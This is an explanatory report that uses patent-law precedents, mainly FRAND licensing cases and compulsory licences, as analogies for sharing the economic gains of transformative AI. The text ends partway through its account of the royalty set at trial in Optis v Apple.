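# Compulsory licensing precedents for sharing the gains from transformative AI

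## What is compulsory licensing, and why is it raised for AI?

Under a compulsory licence, a state or court allows someone to use protected technology without the owner's consent, usually for payment. Most compulsory patent licences are for medicines, but the law in principle allows them for any patented invention. In the United States, for instance, the Atomic Energy Act and the Clean Air Act provide for such licences, though officials have seldom if ever used those provisions.

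Compulsory licensing comes up for AI because a few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable systems, while governments and researchers in many countries want the gains shared more widely. Owners of other valuable technologies have also faced demands to share them. Mobile-phone companies promise to license essential patents on fair terms, governments have licensed medicines over the objections of drug companies, and competition authorities have ordered dominant firms to deal with their rivals. These cases differ in who imposed the duty and what the owner had to hand over, and those differences affect how well each case serves as a model for AI.

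### Patents, trade secrets, licences and royalties

A patent gives its owner the exclusive right to decide who may make, use or sell an invention, generally for 20 years from the filing date. In return, the owner must disclose the invention in enough detail for a person of ordinary skill in the field to reproduce it. For example, Volvo could have used its patent on the three-point seat belt, which its engineer Nils Bohlin invented in 1959, to keep rivals from fitting the belt or to charge them for each car. Instead, the company let every manufacturer use the design for free, as Gabriel and Kasirzadeh recount in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026). No patent applies worldwide, so an inventor must obtain one country by country, or through a regional office that acts for several countries, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* on patents from the World Intellectual Property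 Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency.

A trade secret is confidential information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to protect. It needs no registration and has no expiry date. WIPO's *Frequently Asked Questions* on trade secrets give the Coca-Cola formula and software source code as examples. The protection is narrower than a patent's, since the law forbids only dishonest ways of getting the information. A competitor may use what it learns by working out the same process independently or by buying the product and taking it apart. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe an early case of business secrecy from the 1600s, in which the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, invented obstetric forceps and hid them from other practitioners for more than three generations. Their advantage ended after 1723, when the Flemish surgeon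 Jan Palfijn published a similar instrument that he had devised himself.

Many firms patent an invention but keep the know-how secret. Know-how is the unpatented knowledge that makes the technology work well in practice.

A licence is the owner's permission for somebody else to use the technology for a stated purpose, territory and period, while the owner keeps the underlying right. A royalty is the payment for that permission. For example, a company that has patented a water filter but has no factory in Kenya might license a manufacturer in Nairobi for ten years at a royalty of 4 per cent, or $2 on a $50 filter. The licence protects the manufacturer from a lawsuit by the company, but does not by itself provide the know-how to make the filters. If the published patent leaves out a production technique, the manufacturer has to work it out or buy it separately.

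### Four instruments that open a technology to others

Public debate often treats the following four instruments as one.

| Instrument | Who acts | Whose consent it needs | Who receives payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRAND promise | The patent owner, at the request of a standards body | The owner's | The owner, at a rate the parties negotiate or a court sets |
| Compulsory licence | A state or court | No private party's | The owner |
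| Treaty waiver | Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), acting together | Other governments' | Nobody under the waiver itself; its terms and national law settle the matter |
| Antitrust order | A competition authority or court, after finding anti-competitive conduct | No private party's | Usually the owner, though the authority may lower the sum |

FRAND stands for fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory, the terms on which some patent owners promise to license their inventions. The promise matters because a technical standard such as 4G may incorporate patented inventions, which anyone building a product to that standard then has to use. Lawyers call these patents standard-essential patents (SEPs). The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) says in *Intellectual Property Rights (IPRs)* that it aims to balance public use of standards against the rights of owners.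 Under ETSI's *IPR Policy*, when an essential patent comes to the institute's attention, the Director-General asks the owner to give, within three months, an irrevocable written undertaking to grant licences on FRAND terms. The owner can decline. The undertaking does not set a price, and it does not cover trade secrets or confidential information, which the policy's definition of intellectual property excludes (ETSI, 2018).

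A compulsory licence does not require the owner's agreement. The main international rule on such licences is Article 31 of TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property. The article allows a member state to authorise use of a patent without the owner's consent, subject to conditions that include "adequate remuneration" for the owner. The user may be a private company or the government itself.

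A waiver temporarily suspends some of the obligations to protect intellectual property that governments owe each other under TRIPS, so a government that stops protecting a patent faces no trade complaint. The patent remains valid under national law until that government acts. The WTO's founding agreement lets ministers grant a waiver in exceptional circumstances if three-fourths of the members support it. In practice, according to the South Centre's *WTO Reform Proposals on Decision Making* (2026), members still decide by consensus, which means that no member present formally objects, and voting is the fallback. A determined minority can therefore delay a waiver for a long time.

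The WTO's June 2022 decision on COVID-19 vaccines clarified existing rules on compulsory licences and temporarily relaxed one restriction, on exports. News coverage commonly called it a patent waiver, which can mislead. In *Ministerial Decision on the Trips Agreement (WTO)*, the law professor Ana Santos Rutschman (2022) concludes that it was not "a waiver proper". Patent owners were still entitled to payment, and the decision did not cover trade secrets.

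Under antitrust law, a competition authority can order a company to license or supply its rivals only after showing that the company abused its position. The order may be a compulsory patent licence, so antitrust orders and compulsory licensing overlap. In such cases, TRIPS lets governments skip the usual attempt to negotiate with the patent owner first, and lets them consider the need to correct the abuse when they set the payment. An antitrust order can also extend to things that no patent covers, such as data or technical information.

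The requirement of misconduct limits what antitrust law can do about AI. In many legal systems, a company that became dominant by building a better product has committed no violation for a court to remedy. Some proposals would avoid this problem by imposing duties in advance, such as requiring digital platforms to share data with rivals. Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* opposes such mandates, arguing that they would discourage companies from building platforms and that ordinary antitrust remedies can deal with abuse when it occurs. That argument is fairly strong if the worry is exclusionary conduct, but it does little to address the worry that a lawfully acquired lead in AI leaves most of the world's population with a small share of the gains.

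The term "compulsory licence for AI" can also cause confusion, because in current policy debates it often means a licence that AI companies would receive. García, in a symposium on the website ProMarket, suggests compulsory licences for training data because large AI firms can afford deals with publishers such as the New York Times and small ones cannot. An Indian government working paper went further in December 2025. It proposed a mandatory blanket licence to train on any lawfully accessed work, with no opt-out for authors and a royalty set as a fixed percentage of AI revenue, according to Plagiarism Today's *Is Compulsory Licensing for AI the Future?* (2025). The unwilling licensors in these schemes are authors and publishers, whereas in benefit sharing the unwilling licensor would be the AI developer.

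### Why AI raises the question

Benefit sharing means deliberate efforts to spread the economic or social gains of a technology beyond its owners and their home countries. The stakes are highest with transformative AI, AI that changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. If a handful of companies owned such AI, the ordinary rules about who profits from an invention would determine much of the world's distribution of income.

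Gabriel, who works at Google DeepMind, and Kasirzadeh argue on moral grounds that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. They base this claim on human rights, the good that sharing would do, the unfairness of birthplace deciding a person's prospects, the debt that every invention owes to earlier knowledge, and injustice in the world economy. One objection is that inventors earn a right to the rewards of their work, and that fewer people will invest without those rewards. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that contributors may deserve larger returns than others, but reject any claim to exclusive benefit. A licence that pays the owner fits that position reasonably well, though they do not single it out.

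*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, is the fullest survey of practical options. It distinguishes three motives for sharing. Some advocates want faster growth in poorer countries. Others want those countries to be able to develop and regulate AI themselves, without depending on foreign suppliers. A third group, which includes governments of leading AI states, sees sharing as a way to win partners or secure cooperation on safety. These motives favour different policies in practice. A cash transfer, for example, may satisfy advocates of growth but do very little for those who want poorer countries to develop and regulate their own AI.

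Dennis and colleagues then set out three routes, which correspond roughly to the inputs, products and profits of the industry.

- *Sharing development resources.* These are computing power, skilled people, data, and information about how developers train their models. States could pool computing power as European countries pool equipment for particle physics at CERN, or subsidise cloud computing for developers in poorer countries.
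- *Sharing access to AI systems.* Users can reach a model through an application, through an interface that connects their own software to the developer's servers (an API), or by downloading the model weights, the numbers learned in training that make a model what it is. Subsidies or lower regional prices could widen access. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which over a year came to at least a fifth of average income per person in low-income countries.
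- *Sharing financial proceeds.* Companies could give away part of their profits, as under the Windfall Clause, a proposed advance pledge. Governments could tax AI profits and spend more on foreign aid, or a public fund could buy shares in AI companies and pay out the dividends abroad. Recipients can spend money on whatever they need most, including things unrelated to AI.

Each route faces the same five challenges. One is that sharing may be redundant if markets spread the technology anyway. By the time Dennis and colleagues wrote, users in more than 150 countries had downloaded free language models, such as Meta's Llama 2, hundreds of millions of times, and prices were falling quickly. But moderate use of one leading model through its API still cost about $18 a month, or 17 per cent of monthly GDP per person in Ethiopia.

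Sharing may also be intractable, because it asks companies and governments to act against their own interests. Foreign aid gives some reason for pessimism, since only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN aid target of 0.7 per cent of national income in 2023. Sharing may also increase risk, by giving dangerous capabilities to people who would misuse them or by drawing more developers into a race that rewards cutting corners on safety. Geopolitics limits sharing too. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips, and states will probably be least willing to share when AI matters most to their security. Finally, sharing can become a means of coercion. If a country runs its public services on a foreign model, the supplier's government can threaten to cut off access.

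Compulsion would help with only some of this. A state can force an unwilling company within its jurisdiction to license its technology, which removes one obstacle, but it cannot make another state do the same to its own companies. Compulsion may also make the security problem worse, because nobody can recall model weights once they have spread.

### Precedents by analogy

Most proposals for sharing the benefits of AI do not use compulsory licensing. None of the three routes in Dennis and colleagues depends on it. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) propose a Frontier AI Collaborative to spread access to leading systems, modelled on public-private partnerships such as Gavi, which subsidises vaccines for poorer countries, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh call their argument "mechanism agnostic"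 and mention open release of models, free services, state provision and coordinated international action.

The licensing precedents apply to AI by imperfect analogy. Patents cover inventions that the owner has already published. Much of what makes a leading AI model valuable is secret, including its weights and the details of its training, so a license to a developer's patents might give the recipient very little. However, an AI company can offer access to its model over the internet without disclosing these secrets, which a vaccine manufacturer cannot do with its product.

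Several tests help to judge how far a precedent applies to AI. The first is whether anyone can enforce the duty to share, and against whom, since a promise to share is easy to make before there are profits to divide. The second is who sets the price. A court or agency has to turn standards such as "fair", "reasonable" and "adequate" into a number, and the parties will disagree about it. The third is whether the arrangement works across borders. Patents are national rights, and most of the people whom benefit sharing should reach live outside the countries that have legal power over the leading developers.

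The last test is whether the recipient gets something usable. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh define material benefit as goods or services that a person is in a position to experience, excluding opportunities that depend on further conditions. Dennis and colleagues similarly note that computing power is of limited value without skilled people, as is training data without computing power, and that about a third of the world's population lacks reliable internet access.

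## Does a promise to license on fair terms bind the company that makes it?

Courts in Britain, the European Union and the United States have all given legal force to FRAND promises, but they relied on different bodies of law, which affects what a user gets from the promise. Users cannot get the technology for free or set their own price in any of the three. In England, a user that turns down fair terms can lose the right to sell its products.

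### From a declaration to a contract

The process of making a FRAND promise usually begins while engineers are still drafting a standard. ETSI's policy requires members to make reasonable efforts to tell the institute about any of their patents that might be essential to the standard, though they need not search their files for such patents. The patent owner then gives or refuses the FRAND undertaking on an ETSI form, and may make it conditional on licensees offering their own essential patents in return.

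An owner that refuses to make the promise may be left out of the standard. If it refuses before publication, ETSI's General Assembly looks for another technology that the patent does not block, and if there is none, work on the standard stops. If the refusal emerges after publication, members can vote to have a committee redesign the standard around the patent. As a last resort, ETSI can ask the European Commission to act, for example by not recognising the standard. In return for its promise, the owner therefore gets a place in a standard for which every manufacturer will need a licence. In *Huawei v ZTE* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) stressed that the patent had become standard-essential only in return for the owner's promise.

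Before a standard is adopted, a patented technique competes with other ways of doing the same job. Once manufacturers have designed phones and network equipment around the standard, they cannot avoid the patent without giving up compatibility. The patent owner can then threaten to have their products banned and demand more than the technique was worth when manufacturers could still choose an alternative. Standards bodies ask for FRAND undertakings mainly to prevent this practice, called hold-up.

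ETSI does little to enforce the undertakings itself. It does not check whether a declared patent is valid or really essential, and its policy does not define FRAND terms. ETSI has said publicly that it takes no position on how its policy should be interpreted and that licensing terms are a commercial matter between companies. If a member breaks the policy, ETSI's General Assembly decides what action to take, "if any". A manufacturer that cannot get fair terms therefore needs a legal claim of its own.

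The patent policy of ETSI, the European telecoms standards body, is a contract under French law between ETSI and its members. According to the UK Supreme Court in *Unwired Planet International Ltd and another v Huawei Technologies (UK) Co Ltd* (2020), a patent owner's undertaking to license on fair terms under that policy creates a *stipulation pour autrui*, a term that two parties agree for the benefit of a third, who can then enforce it. A phone maker can therefore rely on the undertaking even if it has never signed anything with the patent owner.

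The court spent little time on this step. Binctin and de Werra (2021), in *The governing law in global FRAND patent licencing disputes*, count six sentences on French law in a judgment of 170 paragraphs, and say that French lawyers still debate the legal nature of the commitment. The court was brief because English courts treat foreign law as a fact for the parties to prove, and nobody had appealed against the trial judge's finding that third parties could enforce the undertaking. Binctin and de Werra worry that courts elsewhere will nonetheless copy the conclusion without further analysis, because the UK's highest court has endorsed it.

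Companies often sell their patents to licensing firms, so the promise also has to bind the buyer. ETSI's policy treats the promise as an encumbrance that binds every later owner. Because some legal systems may not accept that, the policy also requires the seller to write the promise into the transfer documents.

### Unwired Planet and the worldwide licence

Unwired Planet, a company that licenses patents and makes no phones, acquired its portfolio from Ericsson. Ericsson had licensed the patents to Huawei, but that licence expired in 2012. In 2014 Unwired sued Huawei, Samsung and Google in England over five UK patents. Samsung and Google settled. In three technical trials against Huawei, the court found two of the patents valid and essential and two invalid.

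The trial judge, Mr Justice Birss, ruled on the licence itself in April 2017. *Unwired Planet v Huawei and Conversant v Huawei & ZTE* (2020), by the law firm Bristows, describes the ruling as the first full assessment of FRAND terms by a European court. Birss held that English courts could enforce the undertaking, and that a willing owner with this portfolio and a willing manufacturer with Huawei's almost worldwide sales would agree on a worldwide licence. He then set the royalty rates and other terms. Huawei could accept them or face an injunction, a court order barring it from infringing the UK patents and so from selling the affected products in the UK.

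Huawei appealed, and the Supreme Court heard the case together with a similar one. Conversant, another licensing company, had bought about 2,000 patents and applications in 40 countries from Nokia and was suing Huawei and the Chinese manufacturer ZTE. In August 2020 the court unanimously dismissed both appeals.

Huawei's main objection was that an English court has no power over foreign patents. Only a Chinese court, for example, can decide whether a Chinese patent is valid. Huawei argued that the English courts could therefore set a price only for UK patents that they had already found valid and infringed. The UK Supreme Court agreed that English courts cannot rule on foreign patents, but said that the lower courts had only interpreted a contract, which had to be read in light of the industry's practice of licensing whole portfolios. A manufacturer that doubts some of the important foreign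 patents can ask for a clause that lowers the royalty if it later challenges them successfully in their home courts.

Huawei and ZTE also argued that the Conversant dispute belonged in China. The court replied that Chinese courts did not then have the power to set worldwide terms unless both sides agreed. It did not decide what should happen once courts in several countries claim that power.

Because of the injunction, two valid UK patents were enough to make Huawei choose between taking a worldwide licence and losing the UK market. Huawei proposed that it should instead pay damages equal to a reasonable royalty on the UK patents. The court refused, because a manufacturer that risked only damages would have a reason to wait until the patent owner had sued it in one country after another, and would end up paying roughly what it would have owed under a licence, only later.

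The same reasoning limits the owner. In the court's view, Unwired could not use the threat of a sales ban to extract an exorbitant fee, because it could enforce its patents only after offering terms that the court accepted as FRAND. An owner that refuses to offer such terms cannot get a sales ban, and so has much less leverage over a manufacturer already using the patent.

Huawei also lost on the meaning of "non-discriminatory". Unwired had given Samsung a cheaper licence in 2016, and Huawei wanted the same rate. The court read "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" as one composite obligation, under which an owner must have a single price list based on the market value of the portfolio but need not match the best deal it has given. The court relied partly on ETSI's earlier rejection of a "most favourable licence" clause. Binctin and de Werra find this unconvincing because a rejected draft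 is weak evidence of what members intended, especially members who joined years later. They add that such a clause would let earlier licensees reopen their contracts, while a duty not to discriminate concerns only the terms of a new licence, so rejecting the clause does not make the duty meaningless. If they are right, the promise should protect users against unequal treatment more than it does in England.

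### The negotiation steps in EU law

The EU's leading case involved a patent that Huawei had declared essential to the 4G standard LTE in 2009 and promised to license on FRAND terms. ZTE sold LTE equipment in Germany without paying. The two companies negotiated from November 2010 to March 2011; Huawei named a royalty, and ZTE asked for an exchange of licences. In April 2011 Huawei sued in Düsseldorf for an injunction.

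Under earlier German case law, a user could resist an injunction only if it had made an unconditional offer to take a licence and was already behaving as a licensee, which included paying. The European Commission appeared to think that a user's willingness to negotiate was enough. ZTE had been willing to negotiate but had neither made an unconditional offer nor paid, so the two standards would have led to opposite results. The German court thought the Commission's standard left infringers too much freedom and asked the CJEU to settle the matter.

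The CJEU based its answer on Article 102 of the EU treaty, which forbids the abuse of a dominant market position. A FRAND undertaking, it held, creates legitimate expectations that the owner will grant licences, so refusing one can be an abuse, and a user can raise that abuse as a defence against a sales ban. To stay on the right side of Article 102, the parties proceed as follows:

1. The owner alerts the user to the infringement, naming the patent and the way in which the user infringes it.
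2. The user says that it is willing to take a licence on FRAND terms.
3. The owner makes a specific written offer that states the royalty and how the owner calculated it.
4. The user responds diligently and in good faith, without delaying tactics. If it rejects the offer, it promptly makes a written counter-offer on FRAND terms.
5. If the owner rejects the counter-offer and the user is already using the patent, the user provides security, such as a bank guarantee, that covers past use as well.

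If the two sides still disagree, they can jointly ask an independent third party to set the royalty. In the meantime, the user may continue to dispute whether the patent is valid or essential.

This protection is narrower than a contract in some respects. It applies only if the owner is dominant, which neither company disputed in this case, so the court did not examine it. It also covers only lawsuits that could keep products off the market, such as claims for an injunction or a product recall, so an owner that has skipped every step can still sue for damages over past use.

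English courts apply the steps loosely. In Unwired Planet, Huawei argued that Unwired had forfeited its injunction by suing before it had made a FRAND offer. The Supreme Court held that only the duty to give notice or consult beforehand is strict, and that its form depends on the circumstances. The decisive point was Unwired's willingness to grant a licence on whatever terms the court decided were FRAND. Bristows explain that a patent owner that follows the remaining steps is safe from a finding of abuse, but that departing from them is not necessarily an abuse.

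### Breach of contract in the United States

American courts enforced the promise through ordinary contract law. The leading opinion is *Microsoft v Motorola*, which the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit issued in 2015. Motorola had made this promise to two other standards bodies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) for video compression and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers for Wi-Fi. In October 2010 it offered Microsoft licences at 2.25 per cent of the selling price of every Xbox console and every computer running Windows. Microsoft treated the offers as a breach of the promises and sued within weeks. Motorola sought sales bans in the United States and Germany.

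The trial judge, James Robart, held that the promises were contracts between Motorola and the standards bodies, and that Microsoft could enforce them as a third-party beneficiary, much as a user can under the French rule. Motorola's opening offers did not have to be on fair terms, but it had to make them in good faith and eventually grant a fair licence. He also held that Motorola was not entitled to injunctions on these patents. While the case was pending, he issued an anti-suit injunction that stopped Motorola from enforcing any sales ban it won in Germany.

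A jury found that Motorola had broken its promises and that seeking sales bans was itself a breach. It awarded Microsoft $14.52 million, made up of $11.49 million for moving its European distribution centre from Germany to the Netherlands, out of reach of a German ban, and $3.03 million for legal costs. The Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict. Motorola had agreed to let the judge determine the fair rate without a jury, so the appeal court did not decide whether the judge could have done so if Motorola had objected.

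English courts treat the threat of an injunction as part of the bargain behind a FRAND promise, but in the American case the jury found that Motorola broke its promise by seeking one. The facts explain some of the difference. Unwired had agreed to accept any terms the court set, whereas Motorola based its requests for bans on a demand that the judge later found far too high. The promises also differ in wording. ITU policy says that a patent in a standard must be accessible to everybody "without undue constraints", which is hard to reconcile with a sales ban. The jury was judging Motorola's good faith on particular facts, so its verdict does not establish that a patent owner breaks its promise whenever it asks for an injunction.

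### Tesla and the platform that made no promise

In all these cases, the company offering the licence had made or inherited the promise. That is becoming less common because many owners now license through pools or platforms, which sell access to many companies' patents for one fee. Avanci, which runs such a platform for cars, owns none of the patents and has made no promise to ETSI. If the FRAND duty didn't apply to licences offered through a platform, patent owners could avoid it by having an agent license for them.

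Tesla wanted to launch 5G cars in Britain but considered Avanci's flat licence rate of $32 per vehicle too high. In December 2023 it sued Avanci and InterDigital, one of the patent owners on Avanci's platform. Tesla asked the court to declare that the FRAND licence for InterDigital's UK patents is a worldwide licence to the whole platform, that $32 is not a FRAND rate, and what rate would be (Mishcon de Reya, *Supreme Court clears the road for platform rate claims*, 2026). Tesla also undertook to accept a licence on the terms the court set (Richter, *UK Supreme Court hands Tesla landmark win in Avanci 5G pool licence*, 2026).

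In July 2024 Mr Justice Fancourt struck out these claims. He found no serious issue to try, and thought a court in Delaware, where the main companies have their legal seat, would be a better place for the dispute. The Court of Appeal agreed with him by two votes to one in March 2025 (the patent-law blog Comparative Patent Remedies, 2025). The majority reasoned that patent owners had never promised ETSI to license jointly with others, and that Avanci had promised nothing. In their view, a platform licence was a voluntary commercial offer outside the FRAND obligation, and a declaration about its price would serve no useful purpose.

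In July 2026 the UK Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Tesla, Inc and another v InterDigital Patent Holdings, Inc and others* (2026). It held that the majority in the lower court had addressed an argument Tesla was not making. Tesla claimed only that an owner who chooses to license collectively remains bound by its own promise, not that owners must license collectively. Nothing in the wording of the undertaking suggested that it lapses when several owners use a common agent.

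The court also gave weight to commercial practice. By the time of the appeal, 89 patent owners were licensing 86 car brands through the platform, which replaced more than 7,500 separate licences. Avanci's own barrister had called the alternative a "licensing debacle", according to *Tesla v InterDigital* in Solicitors Journal. Avanci publicly described its rate as FRAND, and some owners relied on the platform licence to satisfy their promises. If separate licences are impracticable, the platform licence may be the only one that can count as FRAND.

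Avanci had made no promise itself, but this did not defeat the claim, because a court can declare what an existing obligation requires without ordering anyone to act. A declaration would not legally bind Avanci to cut its price. But if a judge found the FRAND rate to be below $32, the Supreme Court expected that Avanci would probably reconsider its price, and that patent owners would find it hard to maintain that the platform licence fulfilled their promises. The Delaware court was not an alternative, since it would probably not set a rate for UK patents.

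The decision was about whether Tesla may have a trial, for which its claims needed only a real prospect of success. The Patents Court, part of the High Court, still has to decide whether the FRAND obligation applies to offers made through the platform, whether the only FRAND licence for InterDigital's UK patents is a platform licence, and whether $32 is too much. If Tesla's platform claim fails, it can still pursue a claim for a separate licence from InterDigital. The Supreme Court did not hold that Avanci itself owes a FRAND duty, and it noted that patent owners are free to leave the platform. It also rejected Tesla's broader argument that every offer an owner makes must be FRAND. Owners may make other commercial offers, provided that FRAND terms are available.

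The ruling still has a considerable practical effect, because a manufacturer that dislikes a platform's rate can now sue first, as the law firm Carpmaels & Ransford points out in *Tesla v InterDigital & Avanci* (2026). Previously, it could pay the rate or wait for an infringement suit. Richter adds that no court outside China had previously confirmed that it could set a rate for a worldwide patent pool. ip fray's *Tesla wins UK Supreme Court appeal against InterDigital & Avanci* calls the decision "reckless judicial imperialism" and notes that Tesla already has an Avanci licence for 4G and a 5G licence from Huawei, and has yet to launch a 5G car. The lack of a 5G car counts against Tesla, which has suffered no sales ban, but also in its favour, because it asked for a price before using the technology, as a user acting in good faith would.

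### Hold-up and hold-out

How strictly courts should hold patent owners to their promises depends partly on which abuse is more serious. Manufacturers point to hold-up, and Motorola's conduct is one of their best examples. Motorola demanded 2.25 per cent of the selling price, or $4.50 on a $200 console. Judge Robart set the fair rate for the Wi-Fi patents at 3.71 cents per unit and the top of the reasonable range at 19.5 cents. The danger grows with the number of patents. The LTE standard contained more than 4,700 essential patents when the CJEU considered it, and a manufacturer that accepted terms like Motorola's from even a small fraction of their owners could not sell its product at a profit.

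Patent owners point to hold-out, in which a user keeps selling while delaying payment. ZTE sold LTE equipment without paying Huawei or fully accounting for its past use. Huawei was itself still unlicensed when Mr Justice Birss ruled in 2017, five years after its Ericsson licence had expired. He observed that it had the means of obtaining a licence. Delay costs the user little if the worst outcome is paying the royalty it should have paid already, while the owner has to finance lawsuits in several countries.

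Haas and Mossoff (2023) argue from the owners' side that the ETSI undertaking was never meant to exclude injunctions. They cite as evidence that the present clause replaced a 1993 proposal that would have prohibited injunctions, and that ETSI later rejected attempts to add similar fixed rules. The Supreme Court also concluded that the policy permits injunctions, relying on the balance the policy is meant to strike. Haas and Mossoff infer what members agreed to from a text the members did not adopt, so their historical argument is open to the same objection that Binctin and de Werra make about the "most favourable licence" clause.

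The Supreme Court's answer to hold-up was that a court checks the licence terms before it grants an injunction. That works if the same court does both. In Microsoft's case, a German court ruled that Motorola was entitled to an injunction before the American court had settled a fair rate. The injunction never took effect, but Microsoft moved its distribution centre as a precaution, which was expensive. German courts have had to apply the CJEU's steps since 2015, which should make a repeat less likely.

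Some apparent hold-out is legitimate. Two of the five patents that Unwired asserted in England were found invalid, so a manufacturer that paid on demand would have paid partly for invalid patents. The court cases show that both abuses occur, but they are a poor guide to how often, because companies that agree on a licence without going to court leave no judgment. An enforceable promise probably has to put pressure on both sides, so that the owner loses its injunction if it will not offer fair terms and the user loses its market if it will not accept them.

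### What made the promise enforceable

An agreed price was not necessary, though its absence moved much of the fighting to the question of price, as in the later English case of *Optis v Apple*. The features that did matter were these:

- *A written undertaking.* The owner signs an irrevocable text that a judge can interpret, and the text continues to apply when the patents change hands. Avanci signed nothing, which is why Tesla has to build its case on the promises of the patent owners.
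- *Identifiable beneficiaries.* Anyone who makes products to the standard can invoke the promise. A court can tell who belongs to that group, and its members have enough money at stake to sue.
- *Something gained in return.* The owner's patent enters a standard that the whole industry must use. This makes it hard for the owner to describe its promise later as a mere statement of good intentions.
- *A competent court.* ETSI leaves disputes to others, so the promise would be worth little without national courts that are willing to interpret it and to set worldwide terms.
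- *A costly remedy.* An owner that breaks its promise can lose its injunction and owe damages, and a user that rejects fair terms can lose a national market.

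## How is a fair price set, and why do courts reach such different figures?

A FRAND promise doesn't specify a royalty, so a court enforcing the promise has to calculate one. Courts usually either look at what other companies paid for similar patents, or estimate a fair royalty for the whole standard and give the patent owner a portion of it. Both calculations are simple, but the results depend heavily on inputs that the parties dispute. In *Optis v Apple*, the High Court in London valued a licence at $56.43 million and the Court of Appeal valued it at $502 million. In December 2026 the UK Supreme Court rejected both figures and ordered a new assessment.

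### The comparables method

A comparable licence is an earlier licence between similar parties, which a court uses as evidence of a fair price. Phone makers often pay a lump sum for several years' use of a portfolio. To compare one such deal with another, accountants "unpack" it, which means converting the lump sum into a royalty per phone:

> Royalty per phone = (cash paid + value of anything else given in return) ÷ number of phones covered

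They then adjust the result for the size of the portfolio in dispute:

> Fair royalty = royalty per phone × (disputed portfolio's share of essential patents ÷ licensed portfolio's share)

Suppose a manufacturer licensed a company's patents for 500 million phones, paying $40 million and giving the company a licence worth $10 million to the manufacturer's own patents. The total value was $50 million, so the unpacked royalty is 10 cents a phone. If that company held 2 per cent of the essential patents and the patent owner now in court holds 0.5 per cent, the fair royalty for the owner in court is a quarter of that, or 2.5 cents a phone.

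The parties can contest every input. The contract may put no value on the patents the manufacturer offered in return, and if those patents were worth $30 million, the fair royalty rises to 3.5 cents. If the licence covers future sales, the number of phones is partly a forecast. Some of the money may also settle, perhaps at a discount, claims over phones the manufacturer has already sold.

The parties also dispute whether the royalty should be a sum per phone or a percentage of the selling price. Optis wanted a percentage, which the trial judge had used in Unwired Planet. Apple objected that its phones are expensive for reasons unrelated to Optis's technology, according to RPX's *UK Court of Appeal Issues $502M FRAND Judgment in Optis Case*. Under a percentage, an expensive brand pays more per phone for the same patents. A royalty of 10 cents on a $200 phone is 0.05 per cent of the price,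 and the same percentage of a $1,000 phone is 50 cents.

### The top-down method

The top-down method starts from the standard as a whole:

> Fair royalty = total royalty for the standard × owner's share of essential patents

The total, known as the royalty stack, is what a product maker would owe if every owner of essential patents charged at the same rate. The owners' shares add up to 100 per cent, so if a court applies the formula consistently, the owners together cannot collect more than the total.

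Nobody pays the total royalty in a single transaction, so a court has no market price to observe. In *TCL v Ericsson* (2017), a federal judge in California used totals of 6 and 10 per cent of the phone's price, relying on public statements patent owners had made about a reasonable total while promoting 4G. An appeal court set the judgment aside in 2019 because Ericsson had been entitled to a jury on part of the claim, but it did not rule on the judge's method.

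The owner's share is also uncertain. Courts usually count patent families, each made up of the patents that protect one invention in different countries. A simple count gives the same weight to a basic technique for sending data and to a minor feature that few phones use. The count also depends on how many declared patents are really essential, which ETSI does not check. In the Optis trial, the judge assumed that the whole stack contained 22,000 families, of which Optis owned 135, or 0.61 per cent. Apple needed a licence for only some of Optis's families, for reasons kept confidential in the published judgment (Mishcon de Reya's *Lessons in how not to be fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory*). That reduced the share to 0.38 per cent.

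Courts and parties often use the top-down formula in reverse, to check a royalty that they have derived from comparable licences. They divide the royalty by the portfolio's share to find the total that it implies. The Court of Appeal gave Optis 15 cents a phone:

> $0.15 ÷ 0.0038 = $39.47

If every other patent owner charged at the same rate, Apple would owe about $40 on each phone. Linklaters' *FRAND at the UK Supreme Court* (2026) records that Apple put the appropriate comparison at about $6. With a total of $6, Optis's royalty would be about 2.3 cents a phone, and the Court of Appeal's $502 million would fall to roughly $76 million.

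The implied total depends heavily on the share. The table below keeps the royalty at 15 cents and changes only the share. The percentages are based on $625, the average price of an Apple phone in the Court of Appeal's calculation.

| Optis's share of the stack | Implied total per phone | Percentage of a $625 phone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28% | $53.57 | 8.6% |
| 0.38% | $39.47 | 6.3% |
| 0.48% | $31.25 | 5.0% |
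| 0.61% | $24.59 | 3.9% |

A tenth of a percentage point is only 22 patent families out of 22,000. If an expert reclassifies 22 of Optis's families as essential or inessential, the implied total changes by $8 to $14 a phone. The check is good enough for ruling out an absurd royalty, but much too rough for choosing between two plausible ones.

### The trial figure in Optis v Apple

Optis, an American company, owns patents on mobile-phone standards including 4G. It approached Apple about a licence in early 2017 and sued in London in February 2019. Earlier trials established that Apple was using six valid and essential patents, and Apple eventually committed to taking whatever licence the court considered FRAND, according to the case summary in the UK Supreme Court's *Optis Cellular Technology LLC and others (Respondents) v Apple Retail UK Limited*. This left the court to decide the price and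 other terms. Optis claimed as much as $7.4 billion at trial, as RPX notes.

In his May 2023 judgment, Mr Justice Marcus Smith had little confidence in the licences Optis put forward, which he called "worse than useless" (Comparative Patent Remedies (2025)). Most of the companies that had signed them were small and in no position to resist. He also found that Optis had signed the licences to create favourable evidence for the lawsuit. If every patent owner charged the rates in these licences, no phone maker could stay in business.

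He therefore turned to licences that Apple had taken from other patent owners. But he rejected the calculations of both sides' accounting experts and devised his own. He used the lump sums Apple had paid to estimate an annual price for the whole stack, then gave Optis its 0.38 per cent, which came to $5.13 million a year. He charged Apple for 11 years, six of them in the past:

> $5.13 million × 11 = $56.43 million

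To this he added compound interest at 5 per cent a year, according to Comparative Patent Remedies' *Some Thoughts on Optis v. Apple* (2023).

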